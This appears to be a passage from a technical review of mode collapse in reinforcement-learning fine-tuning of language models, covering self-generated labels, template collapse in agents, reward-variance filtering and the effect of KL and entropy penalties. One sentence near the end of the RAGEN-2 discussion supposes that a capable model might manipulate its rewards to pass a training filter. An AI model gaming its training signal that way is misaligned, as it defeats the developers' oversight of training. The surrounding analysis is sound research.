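Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the cosine between the expected majority-vote update and the verified one was 1 within the margin of error. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. The combined update still raised the expected accuracy on 82% of them, because a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output.

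They then flipped some of the verified rewards. Flipping up to 30% at random did not change the direction of the expected update. Flipping 20% by a shared rule, which marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, lowered the cosine between the expected update and the correct direction to 0.29. At 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

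A collapse onto "0" fits the second case. Once the same wrong answer wins the vote on many unrelated questions, those errors all make the same few tokens more likely. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible if errors start out specific to each question and later become shared. Nobody has yet shown this change within a single run. Wilson and colleagues report their training runs only up to step 20, and they do not analyze the sharp rise in entropy that began after step 15.

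The amount of training differs too. With 256 questions per step, 20 steps cover 5,120 questions. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 per step, so their DAPO run peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. Their batches were also smaller than the roughly 40 to 50 questions at which the common signal began to dominate in Qwen3-4B. Small batches can't be the whole explanation, because majority voting also collapsed in experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, which used 128 questions per step.

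Majority voting fell behind verified rewards even in short runs. After 20 steps of training on majority-vote labels, the majority answer of 64 samples was right on 77.2% of 500 mathematics problems, up from 74.7% before training. With verified rewards, it was right on 84.5%. The errors from successive steps also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail where many questions share a misconception, or where training returns to the same questions until their errors accumulate. They recommend fresh, varied questions and labels from the current policy. Using current labels conflicts with using fixed labels to prevent collapse. In their measurements, labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as current ones but reproduced much less of the update that verified rewards give.

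The same reasoning applies to a judge that accepts one lead-in phrase on most questions. Its error is the same each time, so a larger batch would not average it out.

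## Can outputs look varied and still ignore the input?

A generator can stop responding to its condition and still produce varied outputs, like the robot designer that picks at random from the same four designs on every terrain. Anyone who reads a few outputs will notice the constant answers and stock phrases described in the previous section, but researchers can detect this failure only by comparing outputs between conditions.

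### Variety within one input and across many

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made an early comparison of this kind. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. The researchers trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, first by imitation and then with PPO and a KL penalty. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and calculated two scores from a measure of diversity D:

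per-input diversity = the average over posts of D(16 summaries of one post)

across-input diversity = D(one summary from each of the 500 posts)

They used three versions of D. The first counts distinct word sequences, adjusted for length. The second turns each summary into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and takes one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. The third uses a model that predicts whether sentences contradict or imply one another, and gives a higher score for more contradictions.

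On the first two measures, reinforcement learning greatly reduced per-input diversity. Across-input diversity also fell, but much less. The reward model's preferences alone did not explain this smaller drop. When the researchers had the reward model pick the best of 16 summaries from the imitation-trained model, the chosen summaries were at least about as varied across posts as that model's ordinary ones. Kirk and colleagues believe they were the first to show rigorously that RLHF makes outputs for different inputs more alike.

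The contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference in either score, and initial tests on general instructions showed none on any measure. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, work poorly on longer answers. They also suspect that RLHF models' tendency to write more distorts the comparisons.

Across-input diversity describes the pooled outputs, so it corresponds to H(Y) in the entropy identity from the first section, not to mutual information. A fall in it may only mean that the outputs for each input have narrowed. With the embedding measure, subtracting the per-input score from the across-input score removes this ambiguity. If a generator ignores the post, two summaries of the same post are on average as far apart as two summaries of different posts, so the difference is zero. The difference grows as the average embedding varies more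 from post to post.

Kirk and colleagues also trained five sizes of OPT, an older family of language models. The table shows the two embedding scores for three of them and the difference between the scores.

| Parameters | Training | Per-input | Across-input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | Imitation | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 125 million | RLHF | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 1.3 billion | Imitation | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
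| 1.3 billion | RLHF | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 6.7 billion | Imitation | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 6.7 billion | RLHF | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The difference grew at every model size. After RLHF, the largest model wrote nearly the same summary each time it saw a given post, but its summaries of different posts differed as much as before. The smallest model's summaries did become more alike across posts, perhaps because they shared a style or favored certain topics. Even so, its output depended more on the post than it had after imitation, so these models did not collapse across conditions.

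A test that measures variety one prompt at a time can miss a generator that ignores its input. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the probability that two responses to the same prompt match and divided it by the same probability for people. On survey questions, three of their four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and training on enough human answers brought all four close to 1. But a ratio of 1 shows only that the responses are as varied as people's, not that they suit the prompt. Suppose human designers choose equally among four robots for a tunnel, while a generator choosing for the same tunnel picks equally among four robots for flat ground. Two designs match a quarter of the time in both cases, so the ratio is 1 even though the generator has ignored the tunnel.

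### Identifying a prompt from the reasoning

*RAGEN-2*, the source of the four names in the first section's table, looks for this kind of failure in language-model agents. In each turn, an agent sees the current state of a task, writes some reasoning, chooses an action and sees the result. In Sokoban, for instance, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a grid and can't pull a box back out of a corner.

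Wang and colleagues use the term template collapse for reasoning that varies between attempts but has little to do with the agent's task. An agent working on a box puzzle might describe planning a careful route in dozens of ways without ever mentioning where the boxes are. A developer who monitors only entropy would miss the problem because the text still varies.

To detect template collapse, the researchers take a training batch with P prompts and several pieces of reasoning for each. They calculate the probability the model gives each piece under every prompt in the batch, then check whether the prompt that makes it most probable is the one that produced it. *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the study by Wang, Gui and colleagues, describes this as using the reasoning as a query to retrieve its source. If the reasoning doesn't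 depend on the prompt, this method picks the right prompt with probability 1/P, which is 12.5% for 8 prompts and 1.6% for 64.

The table gives invented log-probabilities for three puzzles, with one piece of reasoning for each. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Reasoning written for | Under puzzle A | Under puzzle B | Under puzzle C | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle A | −20 | −26 | −25 | A, correct |
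| Puzzle B | −27 | −21 | −24 | B, correct |
| Puzzle C | −24 | −22 | −23 | B, wrong |

The test identifies two of the three puzzles, an accuracy of 67% compared with 33% by chance. If the reasoning did not depend on the puzzles, the three values within each row would be equal and choosing the best fit would be a random guess.

Accuracy doesn't measure how close each decision was. A second version of the measure therefore takes the log-probability of each text under its true prompt and subtracts the log of its average probability under all the prompts. In the example, the differences are 1.09 for the first text, 1.05 for the second and −0.31 for the third, an average of 0.61. A generator that ignores the prompt scores 0, and no generator can score more than log P, which is 1.10 here. Wang and colleagues usually divide by the length of the text and rescale the result to make it steadier during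 training.

The test needs no second model because the policy scores its own reasoning. It also needs no rewards, unlike the shuffling test described earlier, which measures how much reward a generator loses when its outputs go to the wrong conditions. Without rewards, the test doesn't measure whether the reasoning is good. For example, if an agent copied the position of one box and then gave a stock plan, its reasoning would still be easy to match to its puzzle.

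### What the measure showed during training

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, for up to 400 steps, normally with 8 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each. Without any intervention, accuracy on the matching test fell early in training, before the success rate did, while the entropy of the reasoning rose. Other easily monitored signs were less informative. Some agents almost always used the required output format even when matching accuracy was low. Reasoning also became shorter in all eight environments examined, but these included a Sokoban run that used the researchers' remedy, so shorter reasoning doesn't identify the runs that collapse.

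The researchers compared runs with different settings for the entropy bonus, the KL penalty and their remedy. They ranked the runs by success and by each measure, then calculated how well each measure's ranking agreed with the success ranking. The best version of the mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success. The correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14.

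A correlation of 0.39 is modest, accounting for about 15% of the variation in ranks. Part of it may come from the remedy, which tended to raise both success and the measure. The result supports monitoring dependence on the input as well as entropy, but a developer could not reliably pick the best run from the measure alone.

### The proposed cause

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which every attempt earns about the same reward. With a group baseline, identical rewards contribute nothing to the reward part of the update, which the researchers call the task gradient. They prove that nearly identical rewards contribute little: for a prompt x, the size of the expected task gradient is at most

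√Var(R|x) × S(x),

where Var(R|x) is the variance of the rewards for prompt x and S(x) is the typical size of the gradient of log π. If the standard deviation of the rewards is ten times smaller, so is the limit on the task gradient.

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't depend on the reward, so they stay at full strength when the task gradient shrinks. Suppose their combined gradient has size 1. If the task gradient has size 9, they account for a tenth of the total, but if it shrinks to 0.9, they account for more than half. In the researchers' account, these terms push the reasoning in the same general direction whatever the prompt, and over many updates the reasoning stops differing between prompts. The entropy bonus meanwhile keeps the reasoning varied within each prompt.

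Even partial drift toward a template reduces the mutual information. The researchers prove that if a fraction α of the reasoning comes from a distribution that ignores the prompt, at most 1 − α of the original mutual information remains. An agent that uses a template a quarter of the time therefore loses at least a quarter of this information.

To provide evidence for the mechanism, Wang and colleagues sorted training prompts into six groups by reward variance. Task gradients were larger in the groups with more variance, while the gradients from the KL and entropy terms were about the same in every group. The researchers write in the main text that task gradients nearly vanish in the group with the least variance, but in a figure caption they write that substantial task gradients persist there and carry almost no useful signal.

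The caption describes a different problem from the one in the argument above, and both GRPO and PPO can cause it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can turn a trivial difference in reward into a full-sized update. The researchers prove that this division amplifies noise in the reward when the variance is low. In PPO, an error in the value function's prediction can give attempts with identical rewards nonzero advantages.

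### Training on prompts with varied rewards

The remedy is to leave the low-variance prompts out of each update. Wang and colleagues rank the prompts in a batch by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones until their variances add up to a set share of the total, usually 90%. Suppose eight prompts have variances of 5, 4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The total is 10 and the first two add up to 9, so the filter keeps those two and drops the other six. In one Sokoban experiment, it kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of 8.

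During training, the filter keeps fewer prompts as the agent comes to succeed or fail consistently on more of them. DAPO, described earlier, drops only the prompts whose rewards are all identical.

The next table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's highest success rate, in percent, without the filter and with it. FrozenLake is a game of crossing a slippery grid without falling into holes, and MetaMathQA is a set of math questions. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

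| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

With the filter, this model's success rate rose most on Sokoban with PPO, by 16.0 points, and fell most on FrozenLake with GRPO, by 3.0 points. The researchers also tested five other language models with PPO. Success rose in 26 of the 36 combinations of model, algorithm and task, stayed the same in 2 and fell in 8, usually by less than a point. The largest gain overall came from a separate model that can read images, whose success rate rose from 19.5% to 79.0% when it played FrozenLake from pictures. The filter also shortened each Sokoban training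 step by 26 to 41%, because the update used fewer attempts.

The filter should help most when prompts differ greatly in their reward variance. Wang and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the variances by their mean in three settings. The ratio was above 1 in two Sokoban settings, where the filter added 3.2 and 4.6 points. It was 0.33 in a FrozenLake run with GRPO, where the filter lowered performance by 5.0 points. When the variances are similar, the filter has little basis for choosing between prompts and mostly throws away data. Three settings are too few to establish a rule, but the ratio can be computed from one batch.

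Reward variance can also come from luck. When the researchers made FrozenLake more random, the filter kept its advantage with up to half of the moves random but lost it at 80 to 100%. At those levels, attempts at the same prompt earned different rewards mostly by chance, and the filter could not distinguish this variation from the useful kind.

### How well the evidence fits the explanation

In the most direct test of the mechanism, the researchers split each Sokoban batch into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate model on each quarter. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the models' success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and their accuracy on the matching test was 95%, 93%, 81% and 73%.

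Wang and colleagues describe both sequences as steadily decreasing, but success is slightly higher in the last quarter than in the third. That difference means little, since each score is based on 512 test puzzles and has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. The larger change is the drop from the top half to the bottom half. We would expect similar results in the third and fourth quarters because their reward variance was almost the same, near zero.

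This experiment supports a link between reward variance and learning, but it is weaker evidence that template collapse causes the failures. The model trained on the quarter of prompts with the lowest reward variance solved only 11% of the puzzles, but its reasoning could be matched to the right puzzle 73% of the time. If the test used the usual 8 prompts, chance was 12.5%, so the reasoning was far from a template. A model learns little about the task from prompts with little reward variance, which alone could keep its success rate low.

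Another set of Sokoban experiments varied how the researchers chose prompts for the updates. The table shows each run's peak success rate and the accuracy of the matching test at that point.

| Prompts used in the update | Peak success | Prompt identified |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% |
| Those that supply 90% of the total reward variance | 38% | 84% |
| Those with at least 20% of the highest variance in the batch | 45% | 36% |
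| The half with the highest variance | 44% | 89% |
| The half with the lowest variance | 29% | 47% |
| Chosen by the length of the reasoning | 16% | 91% |

The two most successful runs had nearly equal success rates, but accuracy on the matching test was 36% for one and 89% for the other. The run with the highest accuracy had the lowest success rate. High accuracy on the test was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

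Training on only the half of the prompts with the lowest variance produced a higher peak than training on all of them. This may be partly because the unfiltered run fell below 1% success at some point, while the low-variance run remained stable. Still, if low-variance updates erase the differences between prompts, the low-variance half should have been the worst choice.

Wang and colleagues also tried keeping every prompt but using only half of the attempts, those with the highest and lowest rewards. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Filtering whole prompts gave 23.6% success and a measure of 1.80. An accuracy can't exceed 1, so the 1.80 is either a misprint or a sign that these figures use another version of the measure. Either way, filtering attempts raised success but lowered the measure.

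The evidence on regularization is also mixed. The researchers report that the measure stayed stable in runs with KL or entropy regularization, as it did with the filter, but fell sharply in the run without an intervention. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these terms erase the link between prompt and reasoning. When they varied the strength of the two terms, entropy changed more than the measure did, and success rarely improved much. The next section covers whether a KL penalty acts independently of the input.

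The filter may also help because of PPO's value function. When a prompt's rewards are uniform, PPO's update may reflect little except errors in the value function's predictions, and the filter removes these updates. This would fit the earlier table, where PPO gains 6.9 points on average and the three methods that don't need a value function gain less: 2.9 for DAPO, 2.4 for GRPO and 0.8 for Dr. GRPO. (For GRPO, the published average is 3.7, which doesn't match the four published changes.) The researchers did not test this explanation.

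The size of the benefit is uncertain too. The filter raised the 3-billion-parameter model's peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% in one table, from 15.6% to 23.6% in another, and from 17% to 38% in a third. Wang and colleagues don't explain why the filtered results vary by more than 14 points.

In one comparison, using more prompts per batch raised success as much as the filter did. Each step had 128 attempts. With 8 prompts and 16 attempts each, success was 15.6% without the filter and 23.6% with it. With 128 prompts and one attempt each, success was also 23.6%, without the filter. The best results, just over 27%, came from using the filter with batches of 32 or 64 prompts.

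Wang and colleagues list several limits of their work. Their analysis treats the task signal and the regularization as separate, although the two may interact during training. They tested only single agents. The filter uses reward variance as a sign of useful information, but variance is a less reliable sign when rewards are rare or noisy. Strict filtering may reduce exploration, and the share of variance to keep needs tuning for each task. A capable model might also learn to make its rewards vary so that its prompts pass the filter.

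### Templated reasoning with the right action

The matching test covers only the reasoning, not the action that follows. An agent could write the same general remarks about every Sokoban puzzle and still make the correct move each time. In this report's terms, its reasoning would have collapsed across conditions while its actions still depended on the puzzle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can narrow while an agent's behavior remains effective. They also distinguish their question from faithfulness, which is whether the stated reasoning is the real basis of a decision.

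Outputs can also share a final answer and still depend on the input. The model answered 0 to the sucrose question in the previous section, as it did to other questions, but the matching test would easily have identified the question from the model's working.

How much templated reasoning hurts results depends on how much the model uses its reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues took the version of Olmo 3 trained to reason at length and made it answer without writing any reasoning first. Accuracy fell by 32% on the coding test HumanEval and by 18% on GSM8K, but only by 8% on the formatting instructions of IFEval. On everyday instructions, a judge found no loss of quality. On tasks like formatting and everyday instructions, an agent could therefore fall into templated reasoning with little effect on its results.

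Developers can apply the same test to the final output. For a model that designs robots, they would calculate the probability of each finished program under each terrain's description and check how often the true terrain gives the highest probability. With four terrains, that would happen a quarter of the time if the model ignored the terrain, however many different robots it produced.

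## Do penalties for leaving the starting model, or bonuses for randomness, prevent it?

KL penalties and entropy bonuses help only partly. With either one, using a single output for every condition is almost never the best policy, but there can be very little to gain from responding to the condition. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, so it encourages responding to the condition if the starting model already does and discourages it if the starting model ignores the condition.

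### The best policy under a KL penalty

Under condition x, a policy with a KL penalty of weight β scores

E_y r(x, y) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all outputs. Combining the two terms turns the score into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x)), where π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so π* is the best policy and its score is β log Z(x). π* multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. As β shrinks, π* moves away from the reference model and the reward comes to dominate.

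Suppose the reference model gives the generic output G a probability of 0.98 and each specialist 0.01, whatever the condition. As before, G earns 0.7 under both conditions, and each specialist earns 1 under its own condition and 0 under the other. With β at 0.1, the best policy under condition 1 produces G 83% of the time and the correct specialist, S1, 17% of the time.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that two outputs are equally likely at the optimum when their difference in reward equals β times the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. In this example, that condition is 0.3 = β log 98, so the more likely output changes from G to S1 when β falls below about 0.065.

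### When the starting model ignores the condition

With such a reference, the best conditional policy scores the average over conditions of β log Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(x, y)/β). The best constant policy, which may still be random, scores the same expression but with each output's reward first averaged over conditions. Log-sum-exp is convex, so the average of its values is at least its value at the average rewards, and the conditional policy never scores lower.

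The two scores are equal only if the function is a straight line between the conditions' rewards, which happens only when moving between conditions adds the same amount to every output's reward. A constant policy is therefore optimal only if

r(x, y) = a(y) + c(x)

for every output the reference can produce. Flat ground that adds 2 to every robot's score would qualify, but a tunnel that stops only tall robots would not. The result assumes a fixed reward function, so it doesn't cover rewards for agreement among the model's own answers.

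The optimal policy can still produce nearly the same output under every condition. If G received a reward of 1 under both conditions, it would tie with the right specialist, and the optimal policy would choose G 98 times as often as that specialist, the same ratio as in the reference, however small β was.

The penalty also reduces the incentive to use the condition. When the reference ignores the condition, the average penalty splits into two parts:

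E_x KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref) = I(X;Y) + KL(π̄ ‖ π_ref),

where π̄ is the policy averaged over conditions. The first part is the mutual information, so the policy pays β for each unit of dependence on the condition. In the example with β at 0.1, the best conditional policy scores only 0.018 more than the best constant one. Without the penalty, the gap is 0.3.

An entropy bonus works in a similar way, because it equals a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution, apart from a constant. It rewards H(Y|X), which equals H(Y) − I(X;Y), so it also penalizes an increase in mutual information unless H(Y), the entropy of outputs pooled across conditions, rises by as much. GX-Chen and colleagues derive that with a KL penalty of weight β and an entropy bonus of weight η, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) exp(r(x, y)/(β+η)). The bonus therefore flattens the reference distribution and weakens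 the effect of the reward.

The next table applies these formulas to the example. The second column describes a network that can't yet tell the conditions apart and can learn only from average rewards, which are 0.7 for G and 0.5 for each specialist.

| Setting | Each specialist, before the network can tell conditions apart | Right specialist, at the optimum | G, at the optimum | Average reward, at the optimum |
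|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 98% | 0.70 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.14% | 17% | 83% | 0.75 |
| β = 0.065 | 0.05% | 51% | 49% | 0.85 |
| β = 0.04 | 0.007% | 95% | 5% | 0.98 |
| β = 0.1, η = 0.1 | 3.5% | 31% | 69% | 0.79 |
| η = 0.1, no KL penalty | 11% | 95% | 5% | 0.99 |

In the first four rows, a weaker KL penalty makes the right specialist the better choice in the end but lets specialists become rarer early on. At β = 0.04, each specialist appears about once in 15,000 samples before the network learns to use the condition, so the network in a real run might never learn when to use it. The KL term in the Sodarace experiments held the policy near an unconditional model, so it would have helped keep specialists from becoming rare but also made the right specialist less favorable in the end.

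The entropy bonus does well in both columns, but the example has only three outputs. A generator that writes programs can produce an enormous number of useless ones, and the bonus makes all of them more likely.

### When the starting model already responds to the condition

Now suppose the reference gives the right specialist 60% of the time, G 30% and the wrong specialist 10%. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives the right specialist 98% of the time. Always giving G incurs a penalty of 0.12, compared with 0.002 under the unconditional reference, and the best conditional policy beats the best constant one by 0.35. If G and the right specialist earned the same reward, the optimal policy would give the specialist twice as often as G.

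Most language models already respond to their prompts before fine-tuning, so a KL penalty toward the starting model depends on the prompt, unlike an entropy bonus. The penalty's dependence on the prompt weakens the explanation of template collapse in *RAGEN-2*, which treats both as pressures that ignore the input. It also fits that study's finding that changing their strength barely changed its information measure.

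In *SuperHF* (2023), Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from LLaMA-7B, an open language model, and fine-tuned it on those that a reward model scored highest. The method uses a supervised loss rather than a policy gradient, but it optimizes a similar reward. Without a KL penalty, the model reached the highest rewards, but its completions became very similar to one another. With a penalty weight of 0.35, rewards were slightly lower, and the completions were about as similar to one another as the starting model's.

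The researchers measured similarity by comparing the wording of pairs of completions from the same dataset, not repeated answers to one prompt. Their result therefore describes variety across pooled prompts, which is closer to measuring collapse across conditions than most diversity measurements are. Some of their models kept apologizing, added irrelevant platitudes to every answer or claimed to work in technical support. But pooled similarity can also rise because the answers to each prompt have become less varied, so the measurement doesn't establish how much the answers still depended on the prompts.

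When training started from an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, a wider range of penalty weights gave both high reward and low similarity. This is consistent with the idea that a more responsive reference model makes the penalty more useful, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

### Two proofs with opposite conclusions

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) prove that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse. They trained a generator to introduce subtle errors into mathematical solutions so that a second model could learn to catch them. GX-Chen and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that KL-regularized training is designed to collapse. Both arguments use the formula for π* above.

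Juneja and colleagues count a policy as collapsed if some outputs have zero probability. An exponential is always positive, so every output that the reference can produce keeps some probability at the optimum, but that probability may be too small to matter. In the example with β at 0.1, the wrong specialist has a probability of about 1 in 130,000. With both weights at 0.01, as Juneja and colleagues set them, if two outputs are equally likely under the reference and one earns 1 less reward, it ends up about 2 × 10⁻²² times as likely as the other.

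GX-Chen and colleagues instead ask whether every high-reward output has a high probability, and they find two reasons why some often don't. First, small differences in reward become huge differences in probability. With β at 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that had the same probability in the reference model. Second, outputs that earn the same reward keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. If one correct answer starts out 15 times as likely as another, it remains 15 times as likely at the optimum, and lowering β doesn't change this.

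Neither definition refers to the condition. GX-Chen and colleagues analyze generation without a condition, for brevity, and note that the same formula applies to each condition separately. A policy that always gives the right specialist uses the condition perfectly, but it would count as collapsed under Juneja and colleagues' definition because it never gives anything else. It would also fail GX-Chen and colleagues' test if another output earned nearly as much.

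Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, also attribute a loss of minority views to the KL term. If 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, a reward model trained on their choices gives the first a higher score. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to give either answer, the optimal policy gives the majority answer 99.9999% of the time.

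One proposal is to give separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty, the policy's entropy and its fit to the reference model. The main experiments used preference optimization rather than reinforcement learning, and measured variety among 16 responses to each prompt. Separating the weights increased that variety with less damage to quality than raising the sampling temperature. On the hardest GSM8K problems, it also increased the share solved within 128 attempts by 10% over standard training, although standard training did best on easier problems. These gains are in variety within a condition, and the researchers did not measure how much the responses depended on the condition.

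### Changing which policy is best

Two methods change the reward so that the optimal policy produces more varied outputs. The table compares their optimal policies under condition 1 in the running example, with the unconditional reference.

| Method | G | Right specialist |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 83% | 17% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 5% | 95% |
| Mode anchoring with a threshold of 0.7, either β | 50% | 50% |
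| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | 41% | 59% |

**Mode anchoring.** GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for a good output and picks an anchor z, the good output that the reference finds most likely. Every good output y then receives the reward

r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

This bonus exactly cancels the effect of the reference model's probabilities, so all good outputs become equally likely at the optimum. Outputs below the threshold keep their ordinary rewards.

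MARA therefore restores variety within a condition, but it doesn't consistently increase dependence on the condition. In the table, it raises the right specialist's share when β is 0.1 and lowers it when β is 0.04. With a threshold of 0.8, only the specialist would qualify, so it would be its own anchor and its reward would not change. G would still have 83% at β = 0.1.

In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. With MARA, many runs ended up producing both numbers almost equally often.

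The researchers also trained a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters on creative requests. MARA's answers received average scores of 1.45 and 1.60, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, from a second reward model not used in training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. MARA produced an average of 4.14 and 4.62 meaningfully different answers per prompt, compared with 3.96 for GRPO. A measure based on embeddings showed no improvement.

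With MARA added, REINVENT, an established reinforcement-learning method for generating molecules, found 4 to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules on two drug-design tasks, each tested at two quality thresholds. These gains were often no larger than the variation between runs, and broader measures of structural variety changed little. Each task had a single reward function, so this experiment could not test whether outputs depended on a condition.

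In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) trace collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward, under which outcomes that are already likely gain more from the same advantage. In their view, a KL penalty opposes this pressure but doesn't remove it.

The proposed remedy divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. If an outcome makes up half of the group, its reward doubles, and if it makes up an eighth, its reward is multiplied by eight. A lower limit on the frequency keeps the multiplier from becoming too large. With exact updates and no KL penalty, the method has a stationary policy in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

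In the example, this policy is both varied and dependent on the condition. But if many poor outputs each earn a small reward, together they can get most of the probability. If 100 such outputs each earned 0.05 under condition 1, they would get 75% of it. The policy also changes when a condition becomes easier and every reward rises equally. Adding 2 to every reward under condition 1 would reduce the right specialist's share from 59% to 39%, although its advantage over the others would not change.

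Scaling may not help a specialist that has already become rare. A group containing only G still has identical rewards. In a group with one S1 among copies of G, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the scaling, so S1's advantages under the two conditions still offset each other.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on problems with several valid hypotheses, where they could measure what share of them the model found.

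| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the results of interventions | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains in variety within a condition. They also give some evidence that the outputs depend on the condition, because a hypothesis counts only if it fits the observations in the problem. The results were sensitive to group size. On causal graphs, groups of 4 gave a recovery rate of 17.6%, and the best setting used groups of 16.

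The drug-design results are harder to interpret because the size of the improvement depends heavily on how the researchers set up the baseline, REINVENT. Sinha and colleagues used the same two tasks as GX-Chen and colleagues. On one of them, Sinha and colleagues found about 1 molecule above the lower threshold in 5,000 evaluations with REINVENT, and 1,478 with the new method. In GX-Chen and colleagues' runs, REINVENT needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find 100 such molecules.

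### Penalties that use a different divergence

The usual penalty, the reverse KL divergence, averages over the policy's own outputs. The forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's outputs, so it becomes large when the policy stops producing something the reference model often produces. Many researchers therefore expect it to preserve variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this expectation. They show that the optimal policy under a forward penalty is β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the running example with β at 0.1, this policy produces the right specialist 67% of the time and G 33%. But two outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference, as they do under a reverse penalty. A forward penalty toward a reference that ignores the condition also discourages differences between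 conditions.

The forward version does have a practical advantage, because it can use saved outputs from the starting model to bring back an output that the policy no longer produces. A reverse penalty estimated from the policy's own samples can't act on such an output.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use this approach in a method called DPH-RL. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the starting model. If most are correct, the question goes into a rehearsal set with the saved correct answers, and training penalizes the policy for moving away from those answers. On the remaining questions, the policy learns from the reward with no penalty. One version of the penalty uses the forward KL divergence, and another uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically.

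The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write SQL database queries, then tested it on SQL and on mathematics, which this training did not include. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The SQL columns cover BIRD, the SQL test closest to the training data. The mathematics column averages six tests that allowed between 8 and 64 attempts.

| Training | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
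|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 60.2 |

On BIRD, the forward and reverse penalties gave almost the same results. On Spider, a second SQL test that differed more from the training data, the model trained with the forward penalty solved 85.7% of the problems within 16 attempts, compared with 80.6% for the reverse penalty. The gap was widest in mathematics, where DPH-RL preserved the starting model's abilities and the reverse penalty did not. Much of the benefit may come from rehearsing saved answers rather than from the direction of the divergence, because DPH-RL still scored 57.9 on mathematics with a divergence between the two directions, set closer to reverse KL.

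Rehearsal should also help keep outputs dependent on the condition, because each saved answer belongs to a particular question and a generic answer would not match it. The experiments measured the number of problems solved, not whether answers depended on the question. Rehearsal also can't teach the model a specialist output that the starting model never produces.

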